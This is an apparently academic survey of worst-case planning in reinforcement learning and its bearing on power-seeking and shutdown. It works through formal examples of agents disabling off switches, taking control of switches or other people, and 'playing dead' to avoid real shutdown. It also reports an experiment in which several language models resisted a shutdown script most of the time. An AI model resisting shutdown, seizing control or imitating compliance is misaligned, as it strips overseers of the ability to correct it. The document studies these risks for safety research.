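Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. In one test, nature chose new success probabilities for two arms each round, from 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and from 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The agent always played the second arm, which guarantees a success probability of at least 0.4. They compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, some of which chose the first arm. This comparison is weak because a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also play the second arm, as they acknowledge. An agent that minimised maximum regret would play it too.

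Their "trap bandit" is more informative. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worse of the two possibilities, a risky world or a safe one, without assigning a probability to either. The Bayesian agents in the table always took the action with the highest expected reward.

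| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian with the right prior, but far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds its median regret was 39.6, about 100 times the Bayesian's and equal to playing the worse arm 99 times. Falling for the trap throughout a risky run produced a regret of about 960, which averages less than 10 per run when only 1% of worlds are risky. The agent's caution therefore caused about four times as much regret as it prevented.

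Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice. The agent chose the best policy at every level of the predictor's accuracy, but they had given it the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

None of these problems has states that the agent can move between. The experiments therefore can't show whether an infra-Bayesian agent would keep its options open or settle somewhere safe. Aryal and colleagues list multi-step problems as future work.

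### Is it unreasonable to plan for the worst?

A common objection to worst-case planning is that people don't, and shouldn't, choose policies this way. Anyone might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but it would be absurd to act on that assumption. Worst-case guarantees may be reassuring, but the worst case can be too far from what usually happens to be a good guide to action.

Kosoy replies that an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many hypotheses and assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. For example, one hypothesis can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis holds and plan accordingly.

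Appel and Kosoy's results make part of this reply precise. If the hub's exits always fail 5% of the time, the hypotheses "at most 40%" and "at most 10%" are both true. Under the first, the best guarantee is only the corridor's 0.63 per trip, while under the second it is 0.90 at the hub. An agent with low regret against every hypothesis must average about 0.90 or more in the long run. A planner who kept the wider "at most 40%" set forever would stay in the corridor and average at most 0.70.

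The reply works only if the agent has a suitable hypothesis and gives it enough weight. In the trap bandit, the agent had no separate hypothesis that the world was safe. Suppose it had one, and put the remaining weight on a hypothesis that allowed both kinds of world. If we ignore anything the agent learned while playing, the losses above imply that it would have played the better arm only if the safe hypothesis had a weight above 96%. The designer still has to choose these weights, so the approach doesn't avoid the Bayesian's problem of choosing a prior.

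Learning also takes repeated trials. Appel and Kosoy's bound for robust MDPs applies to separate episodes, where a mistake in one doesn't leave the agent stuck in the next. If the first failure at the hub is permanent, the agent may never get the evidence that would correct its prior. Its first choice then depends on the initial weights. In the earlier example, it takes the corridor if the hypothesis that allows a 40% failure rate starts with a weight above 0.9.

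## Power-seeking theorems under worst-case planning

Whether the hub beats the corridor depends on how much the agent values the exits, and therefore on its goal. The power-seeking theorems concern choices that are the same for most goals. For a given environment, they compare how many reward functions favour each action.

### What the theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure how well an agent could do from a state across many possible goals. (Later writers usually cite the 2021 version.) The transition kernel stays the same, while the reward function $R$, which assigns a reward to each state, comes from a probability distribution. If $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the best expected return from state $s$, then

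$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction in front turns the remaining total into a weighted average reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. If it can visit the second state but not remain there, POWER is about 0.59 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

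The main argument involves an agent choosing between two rooms with two states each. The agent can stay in either state of the right-hand room but in only one state of the left-hand room, so anything it can do on the left has a copy on the right. If a reward function favours going left, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives one that favours going right. This is because the right-hand room now offers everything the left-hand room did before the swap, and the left-hand room offers no more than the right-hand room did. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour right as favour left.

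Turner and colleagues define a reward function's orbit as the set of all reward functions made by rearranging its values among the states. In their theorems, "most" means that in every orbit, at least as many members favour the larger part as favour the smaller. They prove this for every discount factor, provided that the larger part contains an exact copy of the smaller one and that the agent can reach each part only by choosing it now. Another theorem, for agents that maximise long-run average reward, requires only that the possible long-run behaviours match. It covers many more environments and leads to their conclusions about shutdown.

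Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They consider any decision procedure that chooses between two sets of outcomes, $A$ and $B$, according to a parameter such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if some rearrangement turns every parameter that leads to $A$ into one that leads to $B$. If $n$ rearrangements do this without producing the same parameter twice, then at least $n$ times as many parameters lead to $B$ as to $A$.

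The first example is a Pac-Man game with three possible endings: a ghost eats the player, or the player reaches a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Being eaten is the best ending in two of them, and reaching a fruit is best in the other four. A player that always heads for the ghost is not retargetable, because changing the values does not change what it does.

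Turner and colleagues study agents that act optimally for a single known transition kernel. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem does not require the agent to know the kernel, so it would apply to a worst-case planner if that planner were retargetable, but they did not examine that case.

### The symmetry argument for robust values

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an action has instrumental value only relative to some decision criterion. Replacing expected return with robust value might therefore change which actions are useful for most goals. The following derivation, which appears in neither of Turner's papers, shows when the same actions remain useful for most goals after this change.

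Let $A$ be the smaller part of an environment and $B$ the larger. Suppose $B$ contains a copy of $A$, possibly with extra actions, and no kernel in the uncertainty set allows transitions between the two parts. Suppose also that swapping $A$ with its copy leaves the uncertainty set unchanged, apart from the rows for the extra actions. Let $V_R(A)$ and $V_R(B)$ be the robust values of entering each part under reward function $R$, and let $R'$ be $R$ after the swap.

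Every policy in $A$ has a copy in $B$. With the rewards swapped, nature can do exactly as much damage to the copy as it could to the original. Since extra actions never lower a robust value, $V_{R'}(B) \ge V_R(A)$. By the same reasoning, $V_R(B) \ge V_{R'}(A)$. If $R$ favours the smaller part, then

$$V_{R'}(B) \;\ge\; V_R(A) \;>\; V_R(B) \;\ge\; V_{R'}(A),$$

so $R'$ favours the larger part. Swapping again restores $R$, so each reward function that favours $A$ has its own partner that favours $B$. The majority is the same as for a known kernel.

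The proof also works for linked uncertainty sets, as long as the agent keeps to its policy. It still works if nature has fewer choices in the copy than in $A$, because having fewer choices there can only raise the value of $B$. Ambiguity can therefore overturn the majority result only when nature can do something in the larger part that it can't do in the smaller one.

A uniform contamination set needs separate treatment because nature can then send the agent from either part to the other. A planner that assumes the worst case over this set behaves like an ordinary planner with a lower discount factor, so Turner and colleagues' result for all discount factors applies to it. Their average-reward theorem, which covers the most environments, does not apply because the planner's effective discount factor never rises above $1-R$, where $R$ is here the contamination probability.

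Exact copies are also less common than the two-room example suggests. Suppose one of Pac-Man's ghosts moves at random and the state records its position. If the player dies now, the game is certain to end in one particular state, but if the player survives, no policy makes any single final state certain. The larger set of endings therefore contains no exact copy of the smaller one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their condition hard to satisfy. With an uncertainty set, an exact copy must match what the planner knows about the probabilities as well as the probabilities themselves.

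### When the larger part is less certain

In the hub-and-corridor example, let the reward at each exit be an independent random number between 0 and 1, with the trap fixed at 0. Without failures, at least one of the hub's four exits has a higher reward than the corridor's single exit for 80% of reward functions, because each of the five exits is equally likely to have the highest reward.

Now suppose exits can fail with probability up to 0.4 at the hub and 0.1 in the corridor. If the corridor's exit is worth 1.0 and the hub's best exit 0.8, the corridor's robust value is 0.90 and the hub's is 0.48. After swapping these two rewards, the corridor is worth 0.72 and the hub 0.60, so the swap no longer produces a reward function under which the planner chooses the hub.

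Let $\rho$ be the hub's worst success rate divided by the corridor's. If $\rho$ is at most 1 and the hub has $n$ exits, the share of reward functions that favour the hub is

$$\rho \times \frac{n}{n+1},$$

where $n/(n+1)$ is the average of the best of $n$ draws. With failure rates of 0.4 and 0.1, $\rho$ is 2/3 and the share is 53%. The majority switches to the corridor once $\rho$ drops below 0.625. Adding exits helps only up to a point, because if $\rho$ is below one half, no number of them can give the hub a majority. If the failure rates are the other way round, 96% of reward functions favour the hub.

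The failure rates may again come from the planner's data. The table assumes that each place has the same number of trials, that the trials are spread evenly over the exits and all succeed, and that the confidence level is 95%.

| Trials in each place | Reward functions that favour the hub |
| --- | --- |
| 12 | 38% |
| 20 | 51% |
| 40 | 64% |
| 100 | 73% |
| Unlimited | 80% |

In this example, a worst-case planner with little experience mostly chooses the corridor, and one with a lot of experience mostly chooses the hub. But an agent that always uses the corridor doesn't gather the data that would change its choice.

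These figures also depend on what the trap is worth. If it is worth −1 instead of 0, only 20% of reward functions favour the hub at failure rates of 0.4 and 0.1. If it is worth less than −2, none do. Changing what the exits are worth then retargets the planner no more than it retargets the player that always heads for the ghost.

If the trap's reward is random like the others, 69% of reward functions favour the hub. Even against a corridor that never fails, most reward functions then favour the hub until its exits can fail 90% of the time, compared with 37.5% when the trap's reward is fixed at 0. The hub therefore loses its majority at moderate failure rates only if some outcome is bad for nearly every reward function. The orbits in Turner and colleagues' theorems contain no such outcome, because they include rearrangements of the rewards that make the trap the best state.

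Predictions of power-seeking also depend on the distribution of rewards. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines an agent as having more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). He proves that no complete ranking of situations can predict which of two situations an agent with random goals is more likely to choose, unless we know more about how those goals arise. An agent that likes most outcomes mainly wants to avoid the few bad ones, while one that likes very few wants to make those more likely.

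The hub and corridor example shows the same split. Suppose each exit is either good (worth 1) or worthless, with failure rates of 0.4 and 0.1 as before. If exits are good 10% of the time, 31% of reward functions favour the hub, 10% favour the corridor, and the rest are indifferent. If exits are good 90% of the time, 10% favour the hub and 90% the corridor. With a symmetric uncertainty set, at least as many reward functions would favour the hub as the corridor, whatever the distribution. Without that symmetry, predicting which is favoured requires information about the agent's goals. The 53% figure is specific to uniform rewards.

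Agents with random goals tend to avoid unpredictable choices even when they know all the odds. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, measures how little an act leaves to chance by the square root of the sum of its outcomes' squared probabilities. This is 1 for a certain outcome and 0.5 for four equally likely ones. When an agent chooses among at least three acts, and its desire for each outcome is drawn from the same normal distribution, an act that leaves less to chance is more likely to be the best. This is because averaging over many outcomes tends to produce a middling value, which rarely beats all the alternatives.

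Gallow finds no such bias between two acts, but worst-case planning creates one. Suppose the agent can choose between a certain outcome and a gamble over two others, with all three rewards drawn uniformly. An ordinary planner who knows that the odds are even prefers the certain outcome for half of all reward functions. A worst-case planner who knows nothing about the odds values the gamble at the lower of its two rewards, so it prefers the certain outcome for two-thirds of all reward functions.

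### From counting goals to predicting agents

The theorems would predict what agents do only if their goals resembled a random draw from an orbit. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that designers choose rewards deliberately. He imagines someone who could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most rearrangements of this person's values would favour something other than helping, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to harm her. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but add that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

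This objection also applies to the robust version, which counts the same rearrangements. It also weakens any claim that worst-case planners are safe because most reward functions favour the corridor. An agent rewarded only for reaching the hub's best exit will go to the hub at a failure rate of 0.4, whatever other reward functions favour.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also questions whether counting states measures anything important. Suppose designers build "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. If that prediction is sound, designers have an easy way to keep agents from doing harm. If agents would instead treat all those states as much the same, the number of states is little help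 in predicting what they will do.

Worst-case planning makes Dreamland more attractive whether the agent values the Dreamland states separately or all alike. Suppose Dreamland has four perfectly reliable states, the hub's four exits can fail with probability up to 0.4, and a failure is worth 0. Then 94% of reward functions favour Dreamland if the agent values its states separately, up from 50% without failures, and 52% do if it values them all alike, up from 20%. A majority of worst-case planners could therefore prefer Dreamland even if they saw it as a single state, but only because the hub is so unreliable.

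Turner himself has doubts about applying the theorems to trained systems. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes his argument that trained policies do not optimise reward. Turner and Tadepalli explain that reward changes a network during training, but the resulting network need not pursue reward in new situations. Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies misleading for thinking about alignment.

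Those doubts also apply to the robust derivation, because it compares the best policies for an uncertainty set. A network trained with a robust method may never calculate a worst case. The retargetability theorem could still apply to its training if changing the rewards reliably changed what the trained network did. Turner and Tadepalli speculate about this for advanced reinforcement learning, and no one has tested it for robust training.

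### Control over what is uncertain

A worst-case planner can also try to reduce the uncertainty. The argument is that the planner gains when nature has fewer choices, and since some of those choices represent what other agents might do, it gains by controlling those agents. If this is right, ambiguity could lead to power-seeking even where it makes the planner avoid a broad choice of exits.

Removing some of nature's choices can greatly raise a robust value. Suppose the agent could repair the hub so that its exits fail exactly 5% of the time. With the original exit values, the repaired hub is worth 0.95. A worst-case planner would give up as much as 0.32 for the repair, because without it the planner would take the corridor for 0.63. A planner that averages over failure rates would give up at most 0.15, because it would go to the unrepaired hub for 0.80.

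A worst-case planner with a convex s-rectangular uncertainty set has a reason to seek control but not information. Tarsney, by contrast, treats free information as a form of power, because it can only widen the range of lotteries an agent can bring about. Suppose an inspector could tell the agent the hub's exact failure rate before it chose where to go. This would be worth about 0.005 to an averaging planner but nothing to the worst-case planner, because the rate might turn out to be the worst one, which would leave its guarantee at 0.63.

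The planner also has this incentive only if its model treats some situations as more uncertain than others, so that its actions can change what nature is able to do. With a uniform contamination set, nature can alter the transition probabilities to the same degree everywhere, so the planner has nothing to gain by repairing the hub, locking a door or restraining a person.

Suppose another person will set a switch to one of two positions, which are worth $x$ and $y$ to the agent. An ordinary planner that gives each position equal probability expects the average of $x$ and $y$. A worst-case planner that knows nothing about the person assumes it will get the lower value. If either planner controlled the switch, it would get the higher value. The worst-case planner therefore gains the difference between $x$ and $y$ from control, twice as much as the ordinary planner gains.

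The ordinary planner may also confidently predict what the person will do. If it predicts that the person will choose the first position, that choice will help or hinder it depending on its goal. A worst-case planner with no such prediction acts as if the person will choose whichever position is worse for its goal. It therefore has a reason to take control of the switch whenever the switch affects its goal. This argument doesn't rely on counting rearranged reward functions, so Thorstad's point about designers' choices weakens it less.

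The strength of the incentive depends on what the planner knows about other people. If it knows that the person follows its requests at least 95% of the time, taking control is worth at most 5% of the difference between $x$ and $y$. An agent that can predict people well and expects them to cooperate therefore gains little by restraining them.

Power doesn't always come at someone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all go along with anyone's suggestion. Each can get any pizza, so each has complete power over the outcome without taking any from the others. But a worst-case planner in the group that couldn't rule out an objection would be guaranteed mushrooms only if it placed the order alone. It would therefore gain by excluding the others, even though none of them would have objected.

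Restraining other people can also make the worst case worse. Suppose a caretaker looks after the hub, and exits succeed between 60% and 95% of the time depending on how hard the caretaker works. Without the caretaker, exits succeed exactly 50% of the time. Removing the caretaker eliminates the uncertainty but lowers the worst case from 60% to 50%. Thorstad cites Gallow's related argument that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

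Trying to gain control is itself risky. Suppose the agent could get the repaired hub only by seizing it from someone, and would land in the trap if it failed. At a known success rate of 75%, the attempt is worth 0.71. A worst-case planner would try, because it gets only 0.63 otherwise, but an averaging planner would not, because it gets 0.80 without trying. If the success rate could be as low as 60%, the attempt guarantees only 0.57, and the worst-case planner would not try either. People's responses to an attempt to control them are often hard to predict, so the ambiguity that makes control valuable can also discourage the agent from seeking it.

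### Nature as a figure of speech

One objection to this argument is that "nature" is only a name for the minimum in a formula, so it may be a mistake to treat nature as having motives. If nature were a real enemy, a worst-case planner might burn its spare fuel to stop nature from using it.

Whether a worst-case planner keeps a resource can depend on whether the risk exists only while it holds that resource. Suppose a store of fuel is worth 1 if the agent keeps it and 0.8 if the agent burns it now for heat. If a disaster worth 0 may happen with probability up to 0.3 whatever the agent does, keeping the fuel guarantees an expected value of 0.70 and burning it guarantees 0.56, so the agent keeps it. If the disaster is a fire that can start only while the fuel is in storage, keeping it still guarantees 0.70 but burning it guarantees 0.80, so the agent burns it. An ordinary planner that knew the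 risk of fire was 30% would also burn the fuel.

So the objection is right that a worst-case planner has no general reason to deprive nature of resources, but the planner still has a reason to prevent a specific harm that the uncertainty set allows. With a convex s-rectangular set, an ordinary agent with suitably pessimistic beliefs could follow the same policy, so this explanation doesn't require an adversarial nature. In the switch example, the planner acts like someone who expects the other person to choose badly and therefore has a reason to take over the switch.

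Infra-Bayesian planning weakens this incentive by putting weights on different hypotheses. Suppose that under one hypothesis a fire can occur with probability up to 0.3, and under another the fuel is safe. The agent burns the fuel only if the first hypothesis has weight above two-thirds. Similarly, it would give up less to control other people if it put substantial weight on a hypothesis under which they cooperate.

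### How much power, and over whom

Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents with long horizons tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but acknowledge that they don't yet understand formally when seeking POWER disempowers others. Tarsney leaves the same question open. Thorstad argues that the theorems therefore don't show that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, as claims of catastrophe require. He notes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

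The argument from uncertainty provides part of the missing connection, since it gives a worst-case planner a reason to limit other agents in particular. It does not show that the planner would limit them very much, because the gain from controlling the switch can't exceed the difference between $x$ and $y$. An agent that valued the other person's freedom would also subtract the value it placed on the lost freedom from that gain.

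Tarsney thinks predictions of power-seeking are most reliable for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. This still holds under worst-case planning. An agent with absolute power has every option and faces no uncertainty about what its actions will do, so breadth of options and safety no longer conflict. A worst-case planner and an ordinary one would both value that position at the reward of their favourite outcome. They would differ over whether to try for it, because the worst-case planner judges the attempt by the lowest chance of success it can't rule out.

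## Shutdown when the dynamics are uncertain

Models of AI systems usually represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself and earns the agent no further reward. The agent has no options there, but nature's choice of transitions can no longer affect it either. Thorstad explains that, under the POWER theorems, agents maximising long-run average reward will tend to avoid such states, since entering one prevents them from reaching any other. Those theorems concern known dynamics, but a real agent may not know how likely its operator is to shut it down, or what would happen if it tried to interfere.

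### Paying to stay on

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 if it keeps running and 0 if the operator shuts it down, which happens with a probability between 0 and 0.4. The agent can disable the off switch, but this reduces its reward by 3. A worst-case planner assumes a 40% chance of shutdown, so it expects 6 if it leaves the switch alone and 7 if it disables it, and it disables it. A planner that averages over the range assumes a 20% chance of shutdown, so it expects 8 if it leaves the switch alone and does so. A planner that minimises maximum regret also leaves the switch alone, because its regret is then at most 1, compared with 3 for disabling it.

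Now suppose that disabling the switch may go wrong, with probability up to 0.3, and that the agent then pays the cost and earns nothing. Disabling it guarantees only $0.7 \times 10 - 3 = 4$, so the worst-case planner leaves it alone. If $q$ is the highest possible probability of shutdown and $f$ the highest possible probability that interference fails, the planner interferes only if

$$10(q - f) > 3.$$

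Ambiguity about the operator raises $q$ and favours interference, while ambiguity about interference raises $f$ and counts against it. The value of waiting likewise depended on which payoff was ambiguous.

| What the agent knows | Leave the switch | Disable it | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown has probability 0.2 | 8 | 7 | Leave |
| Shutdown has probability 0 to 0.4 | 6 | 7 | Disable |
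| The same, and disabling may fail with probability up to 0.3 | 6 | 4 | Leave |
| Shutdown has probability 0 to 0.4, and running is worth −5 to 10 | −5 | −8 | Leave |

In the last row, an agent that could switch itself off would do so, because that guarantees 0. This case bears on a dispute about how hard it is to secure shutdown. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves theorems suggesting that agents meeting some mild-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause shutdown, even when they must give something up to do so. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that a person's request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic. Given that evidence, an averaging planner shuts down only if it finds the catastrophe likely enough to outweigh the benefits of running, while a worst-case planner shuts down once it adds the catastrophe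 to its uncertainty set. But a worst-case planner whose set already contains the catastrophe will switch itself off without being asked, and do no work.

Thornley's agents also have definite beliefs about how their actions affect the chance of shutdown. Suppose instead that an agent knows the chance of shutdown is 20% if it leaves the switch alone, but knows only that it is between 0 and 40% if it tampers with the switch. A worst-case planner then leaves the switch alone, even if tampering uses no resources.

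An agent has more to lose when the risk of shutdown recurs. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an agent that faces a known probability $p$ of shutdown at every step and can always remove the risk by giving up a fixed amount of reward. The agent's discount factor is in effect $\gamma(1-p)$, as under uniform contamination, but here removing the risk restores it to $\gamma$. With a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that knows $p$ is 0.01 would give up at most about 50 to remove the risk. A worst-case planner that allows for $p$ up to 0.05 would give up at most 83. If its attempt could also fail half the time and end its rewards, it would give up at most 33.

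### Asking first, and not caring

An agent that wants to satisfy its user may have a reason to leave the decision to them. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and co-authors, a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. In one example, the robot can book a hotel whose value to the user is uniformly distributed between −40 and 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, while asking first is worth 18 because the user will reject a booking with negative value.

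A worst-case planner that knows only the range of the hotel's value would never book without asking, since the worst outcome is −40 if it books and 0 if it asks. But suppose it is sure that the hotel is worth at least 10 and thinks the user may wrongly reject it up to 20% of the time. Booking then guarantees at least 10, while asking guarantees an average of only 8, so it books. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) objects more broadly that the usual argument for deferring assumes the agent welcomes free information. An agent averse to ambiguity may refuse it, as the courier by the lake would.

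In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes making the chance of shutdown irrelevant to the agent by training it to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. According to *Towards shutdownable agents*, this condition, together with some others, implies that the agent never gives up anything to shift probability between different lengths. It would not give up 3 to disable the switch, however wide the range of shutdown probabilities. Thorstad objects that the agent also forgoes harmless benefits. In one small grid world, it chooses at random between stopping after two moves and pressing a button that allows three more, however many extra coins those moves would bring.

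### Does good behaviour survive a small change?

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) studies whether an agent known to shut down in one environment will still do so in a slightly different one. The agent is close to optimal for whichever environment it is in and does not plan for the worst case. Only the designer is uncertain about which environment that is.

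The designer picks a set of safe states that the agent can't leave once it enters. The set might contain all shutdown states, or only those in which the agent shut down within five minutes. A policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal if its value at every state is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. An MDP is $(N,\varepsilon)$-safe if every $\varepsilon$-optimal policy reaches a safe state from any starting state in at most $N$ steps on average.

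To compare environments, they use a bisimulation metric, which measures how differently two states behave. States are close if each action earns similar rewards in both and leads to states that are themselves close:

$$d(s_1,s_2) = \max_a \Big\{ c_R\,|R(s_1,a)-R(s_2,a)| + c_T\, W_d\big(P(s_1,a),P(s_2,a)\big) \Big\}.$$

Here $c_R$ and $c_T$ are positive weights that add up to 1, and $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance, with $d$ itself as the distance between states. The distance between two MDPs is the largest distance from any state in either one to its closest counterpart in the other. The MDPs may have different numbers of states, and splitting a state into identical copies gives an MDP at distance zero from the original.

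The theorem states that for every $(N,\varepsilon)$-safe MDP there is some $\delta > 0$ such that any MDP less than $\delta$ away from it is $(N+1,\varepsilon/2)$-safe. The only condition is that every unsafe state in the new MDP is more than $\sqrt{\delta}$ from every safe one. Since $N$ is an average, individual runs may last much longer.

The proof merges states that behave identically. The remaining states are a positive distance apart, so if the MDPs are close, their transition probabilities differ only slightly. The average time to shutdown varies continuously with those probabilities, so a small enough change in them adds less than one step to the average.

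The merging step has a gap because it copies the action from one state to all states that behave identically and assumes without proof that the policy remains near-optimal. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 1$, and each step of delay before shutdown costs 0.11. Delaying forever costs 1.1, which exceeds $\varepsilon$. But if the agent visits six identical copies of the state in turn, it can delay in five and stop in the sixth for a cost of 0.45. Copying the delay to all six would make it delay forever. If the theorem covered only deterministic policies, this example would contradict it, because the longest time to shutdown rises from one step to six between MDPs at distance zero. The example doesn't contradict the theorem as stated only because the theorem also covers randomised policies, and some near-optimal ones already take about 100 steps in the original MDP.

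Gunter and colleagues also point out that the permitted change $\delta$ may be tiny. Giving every move a $1/N$ chance of shutdown makes any MDP safe by their definition, whatever the agent does before shutdown. An agent can also resist shutdown for a while and still meet the definition.

### Playing dead

Without the condition that separates safe states from unsafe ones, an arbitrarily small change can destroy the guarantee. Gunter and colleagues show this by adding a state that closely resembles shutdown. In it, the agent can take an action that earns a tiny reward $\delta$ and, with probability $\delta$, returns it to a state where it can earn more. They then redirect every transition that led to shutdown to this new state, so the agent never reaches real shutdown. At $\delta = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the new state is within about 0.01 of shutdown in the metric, and the agent stays there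 for 1,000 steps on average before it resumes. They call this "playing dead", after similar behaviour by digital organisms in evolution experiments.

This construction is more like a faulty switch than a deception, because it leaves the agent no route to real shutdown. But suppose the agent can choose between real shutdown and the imitation, and the state it can escape to is worth 5. Playing dead is then worth about 0.05 more than shutting down, so an optimal agent plays dead. For a worst-case planner that can't rule out an escape probability of zero, the advantage shrinks to 0.01.

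Testing may not reveal the difference. If an escape has probability 0.001 per step, it takes about 3,000 steps of observation to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) prove a related result in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*. No number of samples that depends only on the size of the MDP and the desired confidence is enough to certify that a policy will reach its target with probability 1, because the policy may rely on an arbitrarily rare transition. Certification becomes possible if the designer knows a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability.

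### A bound for fixed policies

Language models don't maximise a known reward, so Gunter and colleagues prove a separate result for a fixed policy. A state combines the model's internal representation of its input, a list of numbers, with facts about the world that the model can't observe. An action is the next piece of text the model produces. Safety is now the probability of eventually reaching a safe state, which may be less than 1.

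The distance between two environments adds the changes in transition probabilities to the movements of the internal representations, weighted by how sharply the model's output can respond to them. For small enough distances, the probability of shutdown falls by less than the distance times

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\Big(1+\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\Big)\,|S_{\text{safe}}|,$$

where $|S_{\text{safe}}|$ is the number of safe states. The number $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the unsafe states from which shutdown is possible. It is roughly the share of unfinished runs that are still unfinished one step later. With one safe state and $\lambda = 0.9$, the factor is 110, so a distance of 0.001 costs at most 0.11 in probability. At $\lambda = 0.99$ the factor is 10,100, and the same distance gives no useful bound.

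Playing dead counts as a large change under this distance. If a transition leads to shutdown with probability 1, redirecting it to a state that imitates shutdown changes the probabilities by a total of 2, however similar the two states are.

Small edits to a prompt can also greatly change how often a model resists shutdown. In an experiment that Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and co-authors warned 13 models partway through a series of maths problems that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. The models o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Because a sentence or so can shift the probability of shutdown by more than 80 percentage points, a test result supports conclusions only about very similar inputs. *ShutdownMod* (2026) makes it easier to test many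 situations by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work. It also lets the agent verify a request's signature, so that doubt about who sent the request is less likely to explain a refusal.

### What a joint guarantee would need

Good behaviour that is stable under small changes in the dynamics can still disappear under robust planning. In the switch example, an ordinary agent that knows the shutdown probability is 20% leaves the switch alone, and would do so at any probability below 30%, so its behaviour is stable. A worst-case planner that allows for a probability of 40% disables the switch even if the true probability stays at 20%.

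A guarantee for worst-case planners would have to cover every near-optimal robust policy and every kernel in the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$. If $\tau$ is the time to shutdown and $\Pi_\varepsilon(\mathcal{P})$ contains the policies whose robust value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, it would require

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_\varepsilon(\mathcal{P})} \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}[\tau] \le N,$$

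and a similar bound would have to hold after a small change to $\mathcal{P}$ itself. The set would also have to exclude imitations of shutdown. A total-variation ball around the shutdown state's own row would break this condition, because it lets nature restart the agent.

Gunter and colleagues suggest representing an agent's uncertainty about transition probabilities with one copy of the MDP for each possibility, and treating the agent as unsure which copy it is in. If each copy has a probability, this describes a Bayesian agent rather than a worst-case one.

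The bisimulation metric has the form of a robust Bellman equation. It takes a maximum over actions and, inside the Wasserstein distance, a minimum over ways of matching two distributions. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) proves that the metric equals the robust value of an sa-rectangular problem whose states are pairs of the original states. This connects computing the metric to computing robust values, but does not show how a robust planner behaves when its uncertainty set changes.

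For processes in which no choices remain, *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (2025) identifies pairs of equivalent states that stay nearly equivalent under small changes in probability. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2026) proves the converse, that other equivalent pairs can stop being nearly equivalent after a small change. A designer could use such a test to look for states that seem equivalent to shutdown but may not be if the probabilities are slightly wrong.

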